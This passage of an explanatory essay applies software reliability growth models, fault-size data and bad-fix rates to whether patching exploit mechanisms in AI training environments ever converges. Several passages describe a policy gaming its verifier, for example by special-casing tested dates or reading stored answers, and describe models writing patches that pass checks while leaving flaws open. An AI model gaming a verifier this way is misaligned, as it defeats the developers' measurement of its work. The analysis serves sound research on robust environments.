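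The horizontal axis therefore has to measure effort. In *Software Reliability Growth Models*, Wood (1996) compared calendar time, the number of test cases and the processor time spent on testing, using data from software releases at Tandem Computers. Only processor time gave credible results. Wood's explanation for the failure of test-case counts is that the tests were too unequal. Some suites ran 100 tests in an hour, while a single sophisticated test could take 24 hours and was more likely to find a defect. Defects could still be recorded by the week, as long as the testers also recorded how much testing they did each week.

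Processor time is not a perfect measure either. *Effect of Testing Techniques on Software Reliability Estimates*, by Chen, Mathur and Rego, found that the choice of testing method changes the estimates from Musa's execution-time model. An hour of repeated tests searches less of the program than an hour of new ones, so if testers gradually drift towards repetition, the failure rate will fall for that reason alone. Likewise, ten thousand near-copies of one attempt on an environment search less of it than ten thousand varied attempts.

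### Reading a log of exploits per week

Suppose a developer's log lists 63 exploit mechanisms found over 20 weeks, with the weekly number falling from five to about two. If the log contains only dates, we can conclude little more than that the environment had at least 63 mechanisms. The decline could come from the patches, fewer attempts, or attackers who stopped trying new things.

If the log also includes the number of attempts, all made by the same attacker under the same instructions, the developer can replot the finds against attempts and check for a trend. If the finds follow the Goel-Okumoto curve, the average find comes about 42% of the way through the record, rather than the halfway point expected with no trend. With 63 finds and no real trend, the average would come that early by chance in only about one in 80 records. This is fairly good evidence that new mechanisms are becoming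 rarer for this attacker, which is the second meaning of convergence defined at the beginning.

The developer can also make a short-term forecast. The Goel-Okumoto, Musa-Okumoto and Littlewood curves all predict seven or eight more mechanisms in another four weeks of equal effort. Such forecasts have sometimes been accurate. Wood predicted 33, 33 and 10 remaining defects for three sets of Tandem releases, and customers found 34, 28 and 9 in their first year of use. However, he had to adapt the method to each set, and an accurate forecast of one year's defects does not show that none remained afterwards.

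The same three curves give estimates of 37, infinitely many and 772 mechanisms remaining after week 20. The log contains no good reason to prefer one of these estimates, so a developer's report that 37 remain would depend on which formula they chose.

Even the short forecast holds only while the attacker stays the same. During training, the policy changes with every update, so the slope of a discovery curve drawn from the training log reflects changes in the policy's behavior as well as the patches. To separate the two, a developer could freeze one copy of the policy and run it for a fixed number of attempts after each round of patching. A decline in the number of exploits it finds would not be caused by changes in the attacker, but it would be little evidence of what a later version of the policy could find.

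## Why can the last faults take so long to find?

In the five-fault example of the Jelinski-Moranda model, testers spent 100 of the 228 hours waiting for the last fault, although it was no rarer than the others. In real programs, some faults cause failures much less often than others, which makes the wait much longer. Suppose the five faults have the same combined rate of 0.05 failures per hour, but each causes failures a tenth as often as the one before. The most common fault then causes a failure about every 22 hours, and the rarest about every 222,000 hours, or 25 years. Users would notice no difference at first, since both programs initially fail every 20 hours on average.

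How rare a fault is depends partly on how testers choose their inputs. Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, mentions file formats that begin with a fixed "magic number", which a file must have to reach the interesting parts of the program. Random data will match a four-byte number about once in 4.3 billion tries, so any fault behind it is at least that rare. But a tester who knows the format can reach those parts on the first try.

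### Adams's figures for nine IBM products

Ed Adams of IBM published the best-known measurements of fault sizes in 1984. According to *Engineering Software Under Statistical Quality-Control* (Cobb and Mills, 1990), he examined every failure report for nine of the company's most widely used products over several years and traced each one to its origin. The paper groups the faults by how long one user would run the product, on average, before meeting a given fault. Some of these times are thousands of years, but a fault that one user meets every 5,000 years will turn up about once a year among 5,000 users.

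| Average time for one user to meet the fault (years) | Share of fixes | Share of the failures a typical user sees |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 33.4% | 0.8% |
| 1,580 | 28.2% | 2.1% |
| 500 | 18.7% | 4.4% |
| 158 | 10.6% | 7.9% |
| 50 | 5.2% | 12.3% |
| 15.8 | 2.5% | 18.7% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 23.7% |
| 1.58 | 0.4% | 30.0% |

The two rarest groups of faults account for 61.6% of the fixes but only 2.9% of the failures, while the two most common groups account for 1.4% of the fixes and 53.7% of the failures. The nine products were very similar. For example, the rarest group contained between 31% and 35% of the faults in each product.

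Adams wanted to know whether customers should install fixes for faults that had not yet caused them problems. Installing a fix takes work, and the fix may contain errors. He found that most of the benefit came from fixing a small number of frequent faults, which users ran into early in a product's life. After hundreds of months of use, a typical customer was better off installing a fix only after the fault had caused a problem.

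Cobb and Mills used the same figures to argue for choosing tests in proportion to ordinary use. They calculated that fixing the next fault found this way lengthens the average time between failures 21 times as much as fixing one found by tests designed to cover every path through the program. The calculation assumes that coverage tests find rare and common faults equally easily. Cobb and Mills were also advocating their own development method, which relies on usage testing, but the gap is large enough that the result is hard to dismiss despite both caveats.

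Rare faults matter more when a program runs a lot. Hatton (2001), in *Exploring the Role of Diagnosis in Software Failure*, points out that code inspection can find a fault however rarely it causes a failure. He expects inspection to be especially effective for products that quickly accumulate many years of running time, because more of their faults will eventually cause failures. Training similarly subjects an environment to many attempts.

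Adams's proportions also show how slowly testing reaches the rare faults. Suppose a program begins with 1,000 faults in these proportions, and testers run it as a typical user would, fixing each fault the first time it causes a failure. The expected results are:

| Years of running | Faults left | Failures per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 8.4 |
| 10 | 954 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 809 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 449 | 0.20 |
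| 10,000 | 46 | 0.009 |

The first ten years of running time remove fewer than 5% of the faults but prevent more than 60% of the failures. After a thousand years, nearly half the faults remain, and the program fails about once every five years. Testers can split the running time across many machines, so a thousand years is possible for a popular product. But Adams could only measure faults that somebody had encountered, and a real program probably also contains rarer ones.

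### A worst case for what testing leaves behind

Measuring fault sizes as Adams did takes a great many failure reports. In *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction* (1996), Bishop and Bloomfield derived a limit on failure intensity that holds whatever the fault sizes are.

Consider one fault that causes failures at a rate of φ per run. It survives T runs of testing with probability e^(−φT), and it can cause failures later only if it survives. Its expected contribution to the failure intensity after testing is therefore φe^(−φT). A frequent fault contributes little because testers have almost certainly removed it, and a very rare one contributes little even if it is still there. The worst faults are in between, as the figures for 1,000 runs show:

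| Failure rate of the fault | Chance of surviving 1,000 runs | Expected failures per run afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.005% | 0.0000005 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 0.00037 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 0.00009 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% | 0.00001 |

To find the exact maximum, differentiate φe^(−φT) with respect to φ. The result, (1 − φT)e^(−φT), is zero when φ = 1/T. Substituting this value back gives a contribution of 1/(eT), where e is about 2.718. No fault of any size can contribute more than that on average, so N faults together contribute at most

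N/(eT).

For a program with 50 faults and 1,000 runs of testing, the bound is 50/2,718, or 0.018 failures per run. That is one failure in about 54 runs. After 10,000 runs, the bound is 0.0018, or one failure in about 544 runs.

A program reaches the bound only if all its faults have the same failure rate, the worst possible one for that number of runs. At 1,000 runs, this means 50 faults that each cause one failure in 1,000 runs. Such a program starts out failing once in 20 runs. Testing it for 1,000 runs cuts its failure rate by less than a factor of three and leaves about 18 faults, or between 12 and 25 in about 95% of such programs. After 10,000 runs, it would almost certainly have no faults left. The program that reaches the bound at 10,000 runs is a different one, with 50 faults that each cause one failure in 10,000 runs.

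Like the growth models, the derivation assumes stable inputs and immediate, correct fixes. It also assumes that removing one fault leaves the rates of the others unchanged. *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 2002) adds the assumption that no two faults cause failures on the same input, so that their rates can be summed. The derivation assumes nothing about fault sizes and does not use the failures that testers have recorded.

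Some departures from these assumptions are easy to allow for. If a fault has to cause d failures before developers can diagnose it, the bound is d times as high. With three failures per diagnosis, the 50-fault program could still fail as often as once in 18 runs after the first 1,000. A change in how people use the program is more serious, because earlier runs give no evidence about faults in parts that nobody had used, and T starts again from zero for those faults. Bishop and Bloomfield expect the bound to hold again in the long run, once use has covered all the parts.

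They compared the bound with several failure records. In an experiment on three versions of one program, most of the waits between failures were longer than the bound required, and the one wait that fell far short came from a fault that a repair had introduced. A telephone exchange's reliability was sometimes more than ten times better than the bound, but it dropped later, apparently because the company was installing the system at new sites. Two of Musa's records sometimes fell below the bound but later agreed with it reasonably well.

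These comparisons leave out the hardest step, estimating N in advance. For the three-version program, Bishop and Bloomfield used the 31 faults that testers had found, and for the other records they assumed about 1.5 times the number of known faults. A developer with a new program has no such figure. The invented log of 63 exploit mechanisms discussed earlier was compatible with totals of 100, 835 and infinity, so the bound could vary eightfold or not exist. Bishop and Bloomfield mention the number of lines of code as a basis for estimating N, but there is no obvious equivalent for exploit mechanisms.

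If N is right, the bound is usually modestly pessimistic. When fault sizes are spread evenly over five powers of ten, the bound is about four times too high. For the 1,000-fault program with Adams's proportions, the bound is 3.7 failures per year after a century of running, compared with an expected 1.0, and 0.37 after a thousand years, compared with an expected 0.20.

### Failure rates that fall as 1/t

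Brady, Anderson and Ball (1999), in *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species*, derived a similar limit with a different argument. They first presented their work in May 1996, and learned of Bishop and Bloomfield's result from a conference referee. They use the language of thermodynamics, but the core of their argument is simple. If the failure rate never rises, the rate after t tests is no higher than the average rate up to that point. If one fault is removed after each failure, this average is the number of faults removed divided by t. The number removed cannot exceed N, so the current failure rate is at most N/t. This bound is 2.7 times Bishop and Bloomfield's, but Brady and colleagues consider their own assumptions more general.

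Their second claim is stronger. They argue that the failure rate of a large system follows a curve of k/t, for some constant k, over a very wide range of t, rather than just staying under a ceiling of this kind. This slow decline needs an explanation, because each individual fault disappears exponentially fast.

Testing removes the most frequent faults first, so later failures come from progressively rarer ones. Suppose that about as many faults have failure rates between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 tests as between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, and so on down. After 1,000 tests, most failures come from faults with rates of around 1 in 1,000. After 10,000 tests, those faults are gone and most failures come from faults that are ten times rarer. There are about as many of these, so the total failure rate is a tenth of what it was. Bishop and Bloomfield analyse the same case and find that each tenfold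 range of rates contains 2.3k faults, where k is a constant. Testers therefore find as many new faults between 1,000 and 10,000 tests as between 10,000 and 100,000. The Musa-Okumoto curve has the same long-run behaviour, with k = 1/θ.

Brady and colleagues support this with Adams's data, and say that he misread his table by ignoring the widths of its groups. Each group covers a range of rates about three times as wide as the next rarer one, so equal shares of the faults in every group would give exactly the 1/t pattern. The two rarest groups do have similar shares, 33% and 28%. But among the more frequent faults, the share falls by roughly half from each group to the next more frequent one. Brady and colleagues acknowledge this change of slope, which makes the failure rate fall more slowly than 1/t at first. In the 1,000-fault program, increasing the running time from 10 to 100 years only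 cut the failure rate to a third.

The theoretical argument also has a gap. A program whose faults are all the same size satisfies the N/t limit too, but its failure rate falls exponentially after enough testing. Brady and colleagues have to assume that a large system has a wide spread of fault sizes, and they infer this partly from the difficulty of debugging such systems. So the 1/t curve is better understood as a rough regularity of large programs than as a law of all debugging. The curve must also end if the number of faults is finite. Between 1,000 and 10,000 years, when testing finds most of the rarest group in Adams's table, the failure rate of the 1,000-fault program falls about 21-fold, compared with 10-fold on a 1/t curve.

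On the 1/t curve, the average time to the next failure is t/k, so it grows in proportion to the testing already done. Brady and colleagues note that this figure applies to the tester who produced it. In their experience, when one tester passes a program to another, "a number of important bugs are often found quite quickly", because the second tester tries different inputs. They recommend that testers with different habits work in parallel. The two attackers in the library task also had different habits, as one of them never looked at the project history.

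### How much a clean record can prove

Aircraft controls and similar systems may need failure rates far below any considered so far. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), argue that no statistical method can establish such rates, because the testing would take far too long. They found that reliability growth models did not remove the need for such long testing. A common alternative is to run several separately written versions of a program together, in the hope that they will not all fail at once. Estimates of this design's reliability assume that the versions fail independently, and Butler and Finelli argue that experiments cannot justify that assumption at such low failure rates.

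Under Bishop and Bloomfield's worst-case bound, a program that starts with a single fault needs up to 370 million hours of testing, or 42,000 years, to guarantee a rate of one failure in a billion hours. With 50 faults, it needs about two million years.

Littlewood and Strigini, also writing in 1993, asked what somebody should believe after a test with no failures at all. They began by treating every failure rate as equally likely. A rate of φ has a probability of e^(−φT) of producing a clean record over T hours, so high rates become much less credible as the test goes on. Averaging over the rates that remain credible gives the probability that the program will survive another t hours:

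T/(T + t).

After a program has run for any length of time without failing, it has a 50% chance of running for that long again without failing. To be 99% sure that it will survive a given period, it must first run without failure for 99 times as long. Showing that the risk of failure on a ten-hour flight is one in 100 million would take a billion hours without a failure, or 114,000 years. By the same formula, an environment that has withstood a million attacks has an even chance of withstanding the next million, if they come from the same sort of attacker. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood later described the levels of reliability that anyone can justify scientifically as "relatively modest".

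The formula is pessimistic in one respect, because it ignores the possibility that the program has no faults. Bishop and Bloomfield's 2002 paper considers a program that has a 90% chance of being perfect, which might be reasonable for a small program or when only dangerous faults count. Its chance of running without failure is then at least 90% over any period, however long. Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives only 1% for a period 100 times as long as the test. Assuming a chance of perfection gets around the limit, but the evidence for the 90% has to come mostly from sources other than testing, such as a proof or a careful inspection of a simple design.

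Other critics consider even the modest claims too generous. Böhme quotes John Rushby's 1992 argument that testing a program on some inputs gives little reason to trust it on others, because it may behave quite differently on two almost identical inputs. Engineers can test a bridge at a few critical points, Rushby argued, because its behaviour varies continuously between them. Böhme replies that statisticians can estimate how often new behaviour will appear without assuming continuity. That seems right as long as future inputs come from the same source as the tests, but Rushby's warning still applies to inputs from anywhere else.

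Even a short list of exploit mechanisms can therefore take too long to exhaust. Suppose an environment has ten, where the easiest succeeds once in ten attempts, the next once in 100, and so on down to one in ten billion. Developers patch each mechanism perfectly the first time it appears. After a million attempts, they will have closed about six of the ten, and the others together will succeed about once in two million attempts. Finding the last one will take ten billion attempts on average, or 39 million model updates at the 256 attempts per update that Lu and colleagues use. Because the supply is finite and every patch works, the environment will eventually be clean by the theorem of Majumdar and Chavan, but no developer would wait that long. The remaining mechanisms hardly matter if the attacker keeps searching in the same way, but a different attacker might try the one-in-ten-billion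 mechanism first.

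## What happens when fixes and new code add faults?

Majumdar and Chavan's guarantee that patching eventually succeeds requires every repair to work and no later change to undo one. Both conditions fail in real programs. Stone (2022), of Google's security research team Project Zero, reviewed 18 vulnerabilities from the first half of 2022 that attackers had exploited before a patch was available ("zero-days"). At least nine were variants of previously patched vulnerabilities. One Windows patch had blocked the route that known exploits took but left the underlying error, which attackers then reached by another route. In WebKit, the engine of Apple's Safari browser, developers fixed a flaw in 2013, a change in 2016 undid the fix, and attackers were exploiting the flaw by 2022.

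### Incomplete fixes and new faults

A bad fix can leave part of the old fault in place or add a new one. *Has the Bug Really Been Fixed?*, by Gu, Barr and colleagues, describes a bug in the JavaScript interpreter Rhino whose first two fixes had these problems. The first fix skipped one kind of call, and the programmer admitted in a comment that he had no idea what to do about it. The second fix handled that kind of call but broke other things, and the third fix worked.

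Both can happen in the library task, where the policy special-cases the three tested dates. Adding a fourth date is an incomplete fix. If the developers instead draw fresh dates for every run but leave the right answers where the policy can read them, they close the old mechanism and open a new one. (A patch that makes the verifier reject honest attempts is a new fault too, but it adds no exploit mechanism, so it is left out of the calculations below.)

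An incomplete fix often leaves a smaller fault than the original, while a new fault can be of any size. If the fix handles nine tenths of the inputs that trigger the fault, the remaining inputs cause failures a tenth as often, and ordinary testing takes ten times as long to hit them. An attacker who studies the patch may find them much sooner.

### When each fix adds r faults

Suppose a program starts with N0 faults, and each fix removes one fault but adds r new ones on average. The number r works like the reproduction number of an epidemic, which is the average number of people that each patient infects. With 100 initial faults and r = 0.2, fixing the first 100 adds 20, fixing those adds 4, and so on. The total is

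N0 + rN0 + r²N0 + … = N0/(1 − r),

which is 125. With r = 0.9, it is 1,000. When r is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, so the fixing has no expected end.

To see how long this takes, let testers find each remaining fault at a rate of b per week. Each find lowers the expected number of faults by 1 − r, so after t weeks N0e^(−b(1−r)t) faults remain. With 100 initial faults and b = 0.05, this gives:

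| r | Faults left after 20 weeks | Faults found by week 20 | Faults found in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37 | 63 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 45 | 69 | 125 |
| 0.9 | 90 | 95 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | No limit |
| 1.2 | 122 | 111 | No limit |

The number of faults halves every 14 weeks with perfect fixes, but only every 139 weeks with r = 0.9, which is so slow that a team could easily believe it was making no progress.

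Developers cannot estimate r from the discovery curve alone. When r is below 1, the expected number of finds still follows a Goel-Okumoto curve, but with a higher ceiling and a slower approach to it. A program with 100 faults and r = 0.2 has the same expected curve as one with 125 faults, perfect fixes and b = 0.04. To tell the two apart, developers have to trace each fault to the change that introduced it.

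The threshold at r = 1 is about averages, so developers can still close a small number of mechanisms by luck even when r is above 1. If an environment starts with five mechanisms, r is 1.2, and the number of new mechanisms per patch follows a Poisson distribution, they have about a 15% chance of closing everything. With 100 mechanisms, the chance is negligible.

The same calculation can include incomplete fixes. *New Failure Rate Model for Iterative Software Development Life Cycle Process* (2019) extends the Jelinski-Moranda model with a probability p that a fix removes its fault and a probability r that it introduces another. Leaving out the paper's adjustment for changing requirements, each fix lowers the expected number of faults by p − r. If p is larger than r, clearing a program that starts with N0 faults takes N0/(p − r) fixes on average. With 100 faults, p = 0.9 and r = 0.1, it takes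 125 fixes, the same as with perfect removal and r = 0.2. A single r can therefore cover both kinds of bad fix if we count a fault that survives its fix as one new fault, which is useful because most measurements mix the two.

*A Software Reliability Model Based on a Geometric Sequence of Failure Rates* (2016) justifies its assumption of infinitely many faults on the grounds that fixes can add faults or fail to remove them. This justification is incomplete, because bad fixes alone produce infinitely many faults only if r is at least 1.

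### New code and the steady state

Developers also add features, and new code brings faults of its own. If it brings c faults a week, the expected number of faults, N, changes each week by

c − b(1 − r)N.

When N is large, fixing outpaces the new faults and N falls. When N is small, testers find little and N rises. It settles where the two terms are equal, at

N = c/(b(1 − r)).

For c = 2, b = 0.05 and r = 0.2, this is 2/0.04, or 50 faults. Testers then find 0.05 × 50 = 2.5 faults a week. Fixing them adds 0.5 faults and the new code adds 2, which replaces the 2.5 removed. The total stays at 50, and testers keep finding 2.5 faults a week, for as long as developers add code at the same rate.

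If a program starts with 100 faults, the number falls toward 50. The number found each week drops from 5 to 3.6 by week 20 and 2.8 after a year, so the early record looks like ordinary reliability growth. If a program starts with ten faults, the number rises toward 50.

The steady rate of discovery is c/(1 − r), which does not depend on b. If the testers search twice as hard, they find more faults for a while. Once the number of faults has fallen to 25, they are back to finding 2.5 a week, even though the program is better. A flat discovery curve of this kind measures how fast developers add faults, and an outsider who doesn't know b cannot use it to work out how many faults are present.

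Some growth models include this behaviour. *Selecting Best Software Reliability Growth Models* (2020) lists one by Yamada in which the expected number of failures is

m(t) = a(1 − e^(−bt))(1 − α/b) + αat.

The first part levels off, but the last term keeps growing by αa per week. In another of Yamada's models, the total number of faults grows exponentially, so discovery eventually speeds up.

In an environment, c covers exploit mechanisms that arrive with new tasks, new tools in the workspace and changes to the grading code made for other reasons. While c is above zero, the environment cannot stay free of exploit mechanisms for long, and discoveries become rarer only until they reach the steady rate. Freezing the environment sets c to zero, after which only r matters. Public counts of zero-days also look fairly steady. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026)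 reports 90 in 2025, within the range of 60 to 100 a year seen over the previous four years. Changes in attackers' effort or in detection could also keep such a count level.

### How often human fixes go wrong

The closest figure to r comes from the software analyst Capers Jones, quoted in the blog post *Incorrect bug fixes* (2011). He estimated that roughly 7% of repairs contain a new defect, rising above 20% in very complex and poorly structured programs. If each of those repairs adds one defect, the total number of faults is 1.08 times the initial number at a rate of 7% and 1.25 times at 20%.

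The figures are higher when incomplete fixes are also counted. In *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?*, Yin, Yuan and colleagues examined fixes for bugs found after release in Linux, OpenSolaris, FreeBSD and a commercial operating system. At least 14.8% to 24.4% of the sampled fixes were incorrect and affected users. Among fixes for concurrency bugs, which depend on the timing of simultaneous operations, 39% were incorrect. Unfamiliarity with the code was part of the cause, as developers who had never touched the files involved wrote 27% of the incorrect fixes.

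If r is this low, long chains of bad fixes should be rare, and they are. *An Empirical Study of Regression Bug Chains in Linux* (Xiao, Zheng and colleagues, 2019) traced regressions, which are bugs that break something that used to work. Of 1,542 changes that fixed a regression, 60 (about 4%) introduced another. No chain contained more than three bugs. One of the longest involved a graphics driver and took 290 days to resolve, and the driver's main developer complained of "a regression fix for a regression fix for a regression fix". The 4% is a minimum, because it leaves out new faults that were not regressions or that nobody traced to a fix.

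In the same Linux data, most new faults seem to come from changes other than fixes. The 60 bad fixes were about 5% of the 1,148 changes known to have introduced a regression. The true share due to fixing is probably higher, because some of the other changes may have been fixes for other kinds of bug.

Other sources report what share of *bugs* stem from earlier fixes. In a steady state this share equals r, as in the example, where 0.5 of the 2.5 weekly finds come from fixes. Gu and colleagues attribute up to 9% of all bugs in the projects they examined to bad fixes, and say their method undercounts. The Zero Day Initiative, which buys vulnerability reports from researchers, told Hurley (2022) that faulty or incomplete patches accounted for 10% to 20% of its purchases. In Google's full-year count (2023), 17 of the 41 zero-days detected in 2022 (about 41%) were variants of publicly known vulnerabilities,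 up from 25% in 2020.

The last figure does not mean that r is 0.41, because attackers choose which vulnerabilities to exploit, and a variant of a known one saves them work. Google also lists better detection of variants as a possible reason for the rise, along with worse patching and a stronger preference for variants among attackers. But a policy in training also exploits whatever is easiest to reach, so the high share is still a reason to be wary of patches that block only the observed exploit.

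On this evidence, r for human repairs is usually between 0.04 and 0.25. Bad fixes would then increase the number of fixes needed by at most a third, and even an r of 0.41 would multiply it by only 1.7. Continuing to add code hinders convergence much more than bad fixes do.

### Automated repair

Language models may write patches less carefully than people do, and many of their failures are incomplete fixes. *P2Patch* (2026) describes a repair system that attacks each patch it accepts. Across 101 known vulnerabilities in C, C++ and Java programs, its exploiter got past an accepted patch in 41% of runs. When the system used each bypass to improve the next patch, its score rose from 0.78 to 0.85 on one set of independent security checks and from 0.42 to 0.63 on another, so many gaps remained.

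The usual check on a patch is to repeat the known exploit and run the existing tests. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) points out that a patch can pass all such checks while the defect stays reachable by another path. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports an audit of 877 patches, produced by three systems, that had all passed the tests of a well-known coding benchmark. Running every available developer test showed that 68 of the patches (8%) were wrong. Further generated tests showed that 260 behaved differently from the human reference patch. Reviewers examined 77 of these and judged 22 incorrect and four correct, but could not decide about the other 51. The true share of bad patches is therefore above 8%, by an unknown amount.

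An incomplete fix can also cause failures later. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) describes an agent that had to make a module work under a newer version of Python. The agent's changes passed the tests for that task and the next, but eight of ten tests failed in a later task because other parts of the module still used names that the newer version lacks.

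The figures for new faults vary widely. In *How Safe Are AI-Generated Patches?*, Sajadi, Damevski and Chatterjee (2025) had Llama 3.3, now an old model, write patches for more than 20,000 reported issues. Its patches introduced 135 confirmed security vulnerabilities, while human developers' fixes for the same issues introduced 12. On a smaller set of 2,294 issues, the newer GPT-5.4 nano introduced three and the developers two. These rates are low, but they count only security vulnerabilities that at least two automated scanners flagged in the same file.

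Broken tests are much more common. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), on bugs that needed changes in several places, two of four agents left more failures than they started with, by averages of 1.5 and 2.1. This does not mean r was above 1, because one new fault can make many tests fail. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gave ten models long chains of requests on the same program. Broken earlier behaviour was the most common type of first failure for every model, at 37% to 55%, based on labels assigned by other models. In 1,111 of 1,251 cases with a broken test, the agent had broken something it built for an earlier request. It no longer had that conversation and had never seen the tests, so it was in much the same position as the developers in Yin and colleagues' sample who were new to the files.

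Part of this problem is easy to fix. *TDAD* (2026) presents a tool that identifies which existing tests a change might affect and prompts the agent to check them. On 100 tasks, it cut the share of previously passing tests that the agent broke from 6.1% to 1.8%. Developers of an environment could similarly keep every known exploit and replay it after each change. This would catch cases where a later change undid a patch, as in WebKit, but it would miss new exploit mechanisms and unfamiliar ways to trigger old ones.

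None of these studies measures r for exploit mechanisms, but they suggest that a model that patches a verifier will often leave the mechanism partly open, and that passing the replay test is weak evidence that the patch closed it fully.

### Do programs become harder to fix?

The calculations so far hold r constant, but Meir Lehman and Laszlo Belady's studies of how large programs change over the years give a reason to expect it to rise. According to two of the "laws of software evolution" that they began to formulate in 1974, a program in everyday use must keep changing or become less satisfactory, and its complexity grows as it changes unless somebody works to reduce it. The first law implies that c stays above zero. The second suggests that r rises, because developers are more likely to make mistakes in code that is harder to understand. Jones's estimates, with three times as many bad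 repairs in the most complex programs, also suggest that r rises with complexity.

If r, the average number of faults each fix adds, rises over time, the fault count can start growing again. Suppose a program starts with 100 faults and r = 0.2, nobody adds features, and each fix raises r by 0.005. After 160 fixes, r reaches 1 and about 36 faults remain. From then on, each fix adds more than one fault on average, so the fault count rises. If each fix raises r by only 0.002, the developers remove every fault after about 155 fixes, when r is only 0.51. During the first few dozen fixes, the fault counts in the two cases would be almost the same.

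The evidence for the laws is mixed. Lehman and his colleagues expected growth to slow as complexity built up, but Michael Godfrey and Qiang Tu reported in 2000 that Linux had been growing faster and faster for years. The law of increasing complexity is also hard to refute, because if a program stays simple, the law's supporters can say that somebody must have done the work to keep it simple. *SWE-CI* (2026), which tests coding agents on long maintenance tasks, found that for most models regressions became more frequent but smaller as the work went on. This fits a rising r, but the paper's explanation is that agents meet the easy requirements first and resort to trial and error on the hard ones.

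Lehman exempted programs with an exact specification, much as Arbital's article exempts chess. A verifier that checks whether a list is sorted is close to such a program. A verifier for office work has no exact specification, so its developers are likely to keep adding special cases. They can counter the growing complexity by replacing the accumulated patches with a simpler design, but the replacement is also new code and adds its own faults.

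## Have fault populations in real software shrunk?

To find out whether developers fix faults faster than they add new ones, researchers have to follow one body of code for years and separate its original faults from those added later. Security vulnerabilities suit this purpose because public databases have long records of them. Like exploit mechanisms, they are usually found only by people looking for them, whereas users often run into ordinary bugs during normal use.

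### Four systems with no clear decline

In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla used a 2003 copy of ICAT, a NIST vulnerability database. For each of four operating system releases, he counted the vulnerabilities discovered in every quarter after it came out.

| Release | Date of release | Vulnerabilities found by May 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Windows NT 4.0 | August 1996 | 111 |
| Solaris 2.5.1 | May 1996 | 106 |
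| FreeBSD 4.0 | March 2000 | 39 |
| Red Hat Linux 7.0 | August 2000 | 51 |

A straight line fitted to the quarterly counts of discovered vulnerabilities had no significant slope for any of the four operating systems. The Goel-Okumoto curve did no better, and the fitting program could not fit it to the Windows counts because they were so irregular. Rescorla then took 1,391 vulnerabilities from a wider range of products and grouped them by the year they entered the code. Among the groups from 1997 to 2000, only the 1999 group had discoveries that clearly declined with age.

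When Rescorla pooled all the vulnerabilities, discoveries fell with age, and the fitted curve implied that half of a program's vulnerabilities were found in about two and a half years. But the pooled data exaggerate the decline because many of the products were only a few years old, so nobody could yet have found a ten-year-old vulnerability in them. He concluded that the data gave very weak support for depletion and could not rule out a constant rate of discovery.

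Rescorla asked whether it is worth looking for vulnerabilities. Announcing one puts every user who has not installed the fix at risk, which makes sense only if attackers would otherwise have found the same flaw. If the number of vulnerabilities is enormous, they probably would not have. He therefore suggested moving some effort from finding vulnerabilities to recovering from attacks. This argument does not apply to a training environment, because a developer who patches it leaves no unpatched copies in other people's hands.

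### A slow decline in OpenBSD

In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter doubted Rescorla's data and chose to study OpenBSD, an operating system whose full history they could inspect. Its developers have long prioritized security, and its public archive records every change to the code. Ozment and Schechter used the archive to trace 140 vulnerabilities by hand, each to the release that first contained it. The vulnerabilities were found between May 1998 and November 2005, and 87 of them were already present in version 2.3, the first release in the study.

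Their table of when each vulnerability appeared and disappeared allows the following comparison:

| Period | Found in original code | Found in later code | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First four years (versions 2.3 to 3.0) | 58 | 22 | 80 |
| Last three and a half years (versions 3.1 to 3.7) | 29 | 31 | 60 |

Discoveries in the original code fell from about 14 a year to 8. A trend test found some evidence of a decline after four years and statistically significant evidence after six. Over the same time, discoveries in later code rose from between five and six a year to nine, so the total fell only from 20 a year to 17. Some of this rise was inevitable, because there was no later code at the start. Still, a developer who looked only at the total would have seen little sign of the improvement in the original code.

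The decline was also slow. Half of the known vulnerabilities in the original code took more than two and a half years to find. *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (Ozment, 2005) had shown a faster decline, but in a note added later, Ozment reports that depletion started later and was less rapid in the larger data set.

Ozment and Schechter fitted seven reliability growth models to the 87 original vulnerabilities, and only Musa-Okumoto passed their tests of fit and prediction. Under that model, the estimated discovery rate fell from 0.051 vulnerabilities a day to 0.024. If the fitted curve continued, people would find about 50 more vulnerabilities in the original code over the next seven and a half years.

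The paper also estimates from this model that 67.6% of the original vulnerabilities had been found. That figure is hard to interpret because the Musa-Okumoto model has no finite total from which to calculate a percentage. The falling rate is much better supported than the estimate of how many vulnerabilities remained.

### Why the two studies disagree

The studies dated vulnerabilities differently. ICAT did not record when a vulnerability entered the code, so Rescorla used the release date of the oldest version that ICAT listed as affected. People who report vulnerabilities often check only recent versions, which makes old flaws look young. Rescorla noted that this error should make depletion look faster than it is, so it does not explain why he found none. Random dating errors could still have hidden a weak trend.

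The length of the records matters more. It took six years of data to detect a significant decline in OpenBSD's vulnerabilities, while Rescorla had about three years of data for FreeBSD and Red Hat. If FreeBSD's vulnerabilities had declined as fast as OpenBSD's, a trend test on 39 reports over three years would have detected the decline only about one time in ten. For Windows and Solaris, with more reports over about seven years, the chance would have been slightly better than even.

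Rescorla's results were also less negative than his conclusion suggests. He applied the same kind of trend test as Ozment and Schechter and found a significant decline at the very end of all four records, but dismissed it because the data were cut off there. His caution was reasonable, but it means his study failed to establish a decline rather than showing there was none.

The systems may also have differed. Ozment and Schechter chose OpenBSD because its developers worked hard at removing vulnerabilities, so their result is weak evidence about systems whose developers cared less.

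Neither study could measure how hard people were searching. Rescorla noted that his only measure of effort was the number of vulnerabilities found, the quantity he was trying to explain. People may have lost interest in old releases after new ones replaced them. This matters less for OpenBSD, because at least 61% of the lines in its final version were unchanged since version 2.3, so anyone searching the current system was mostly searching the original code.

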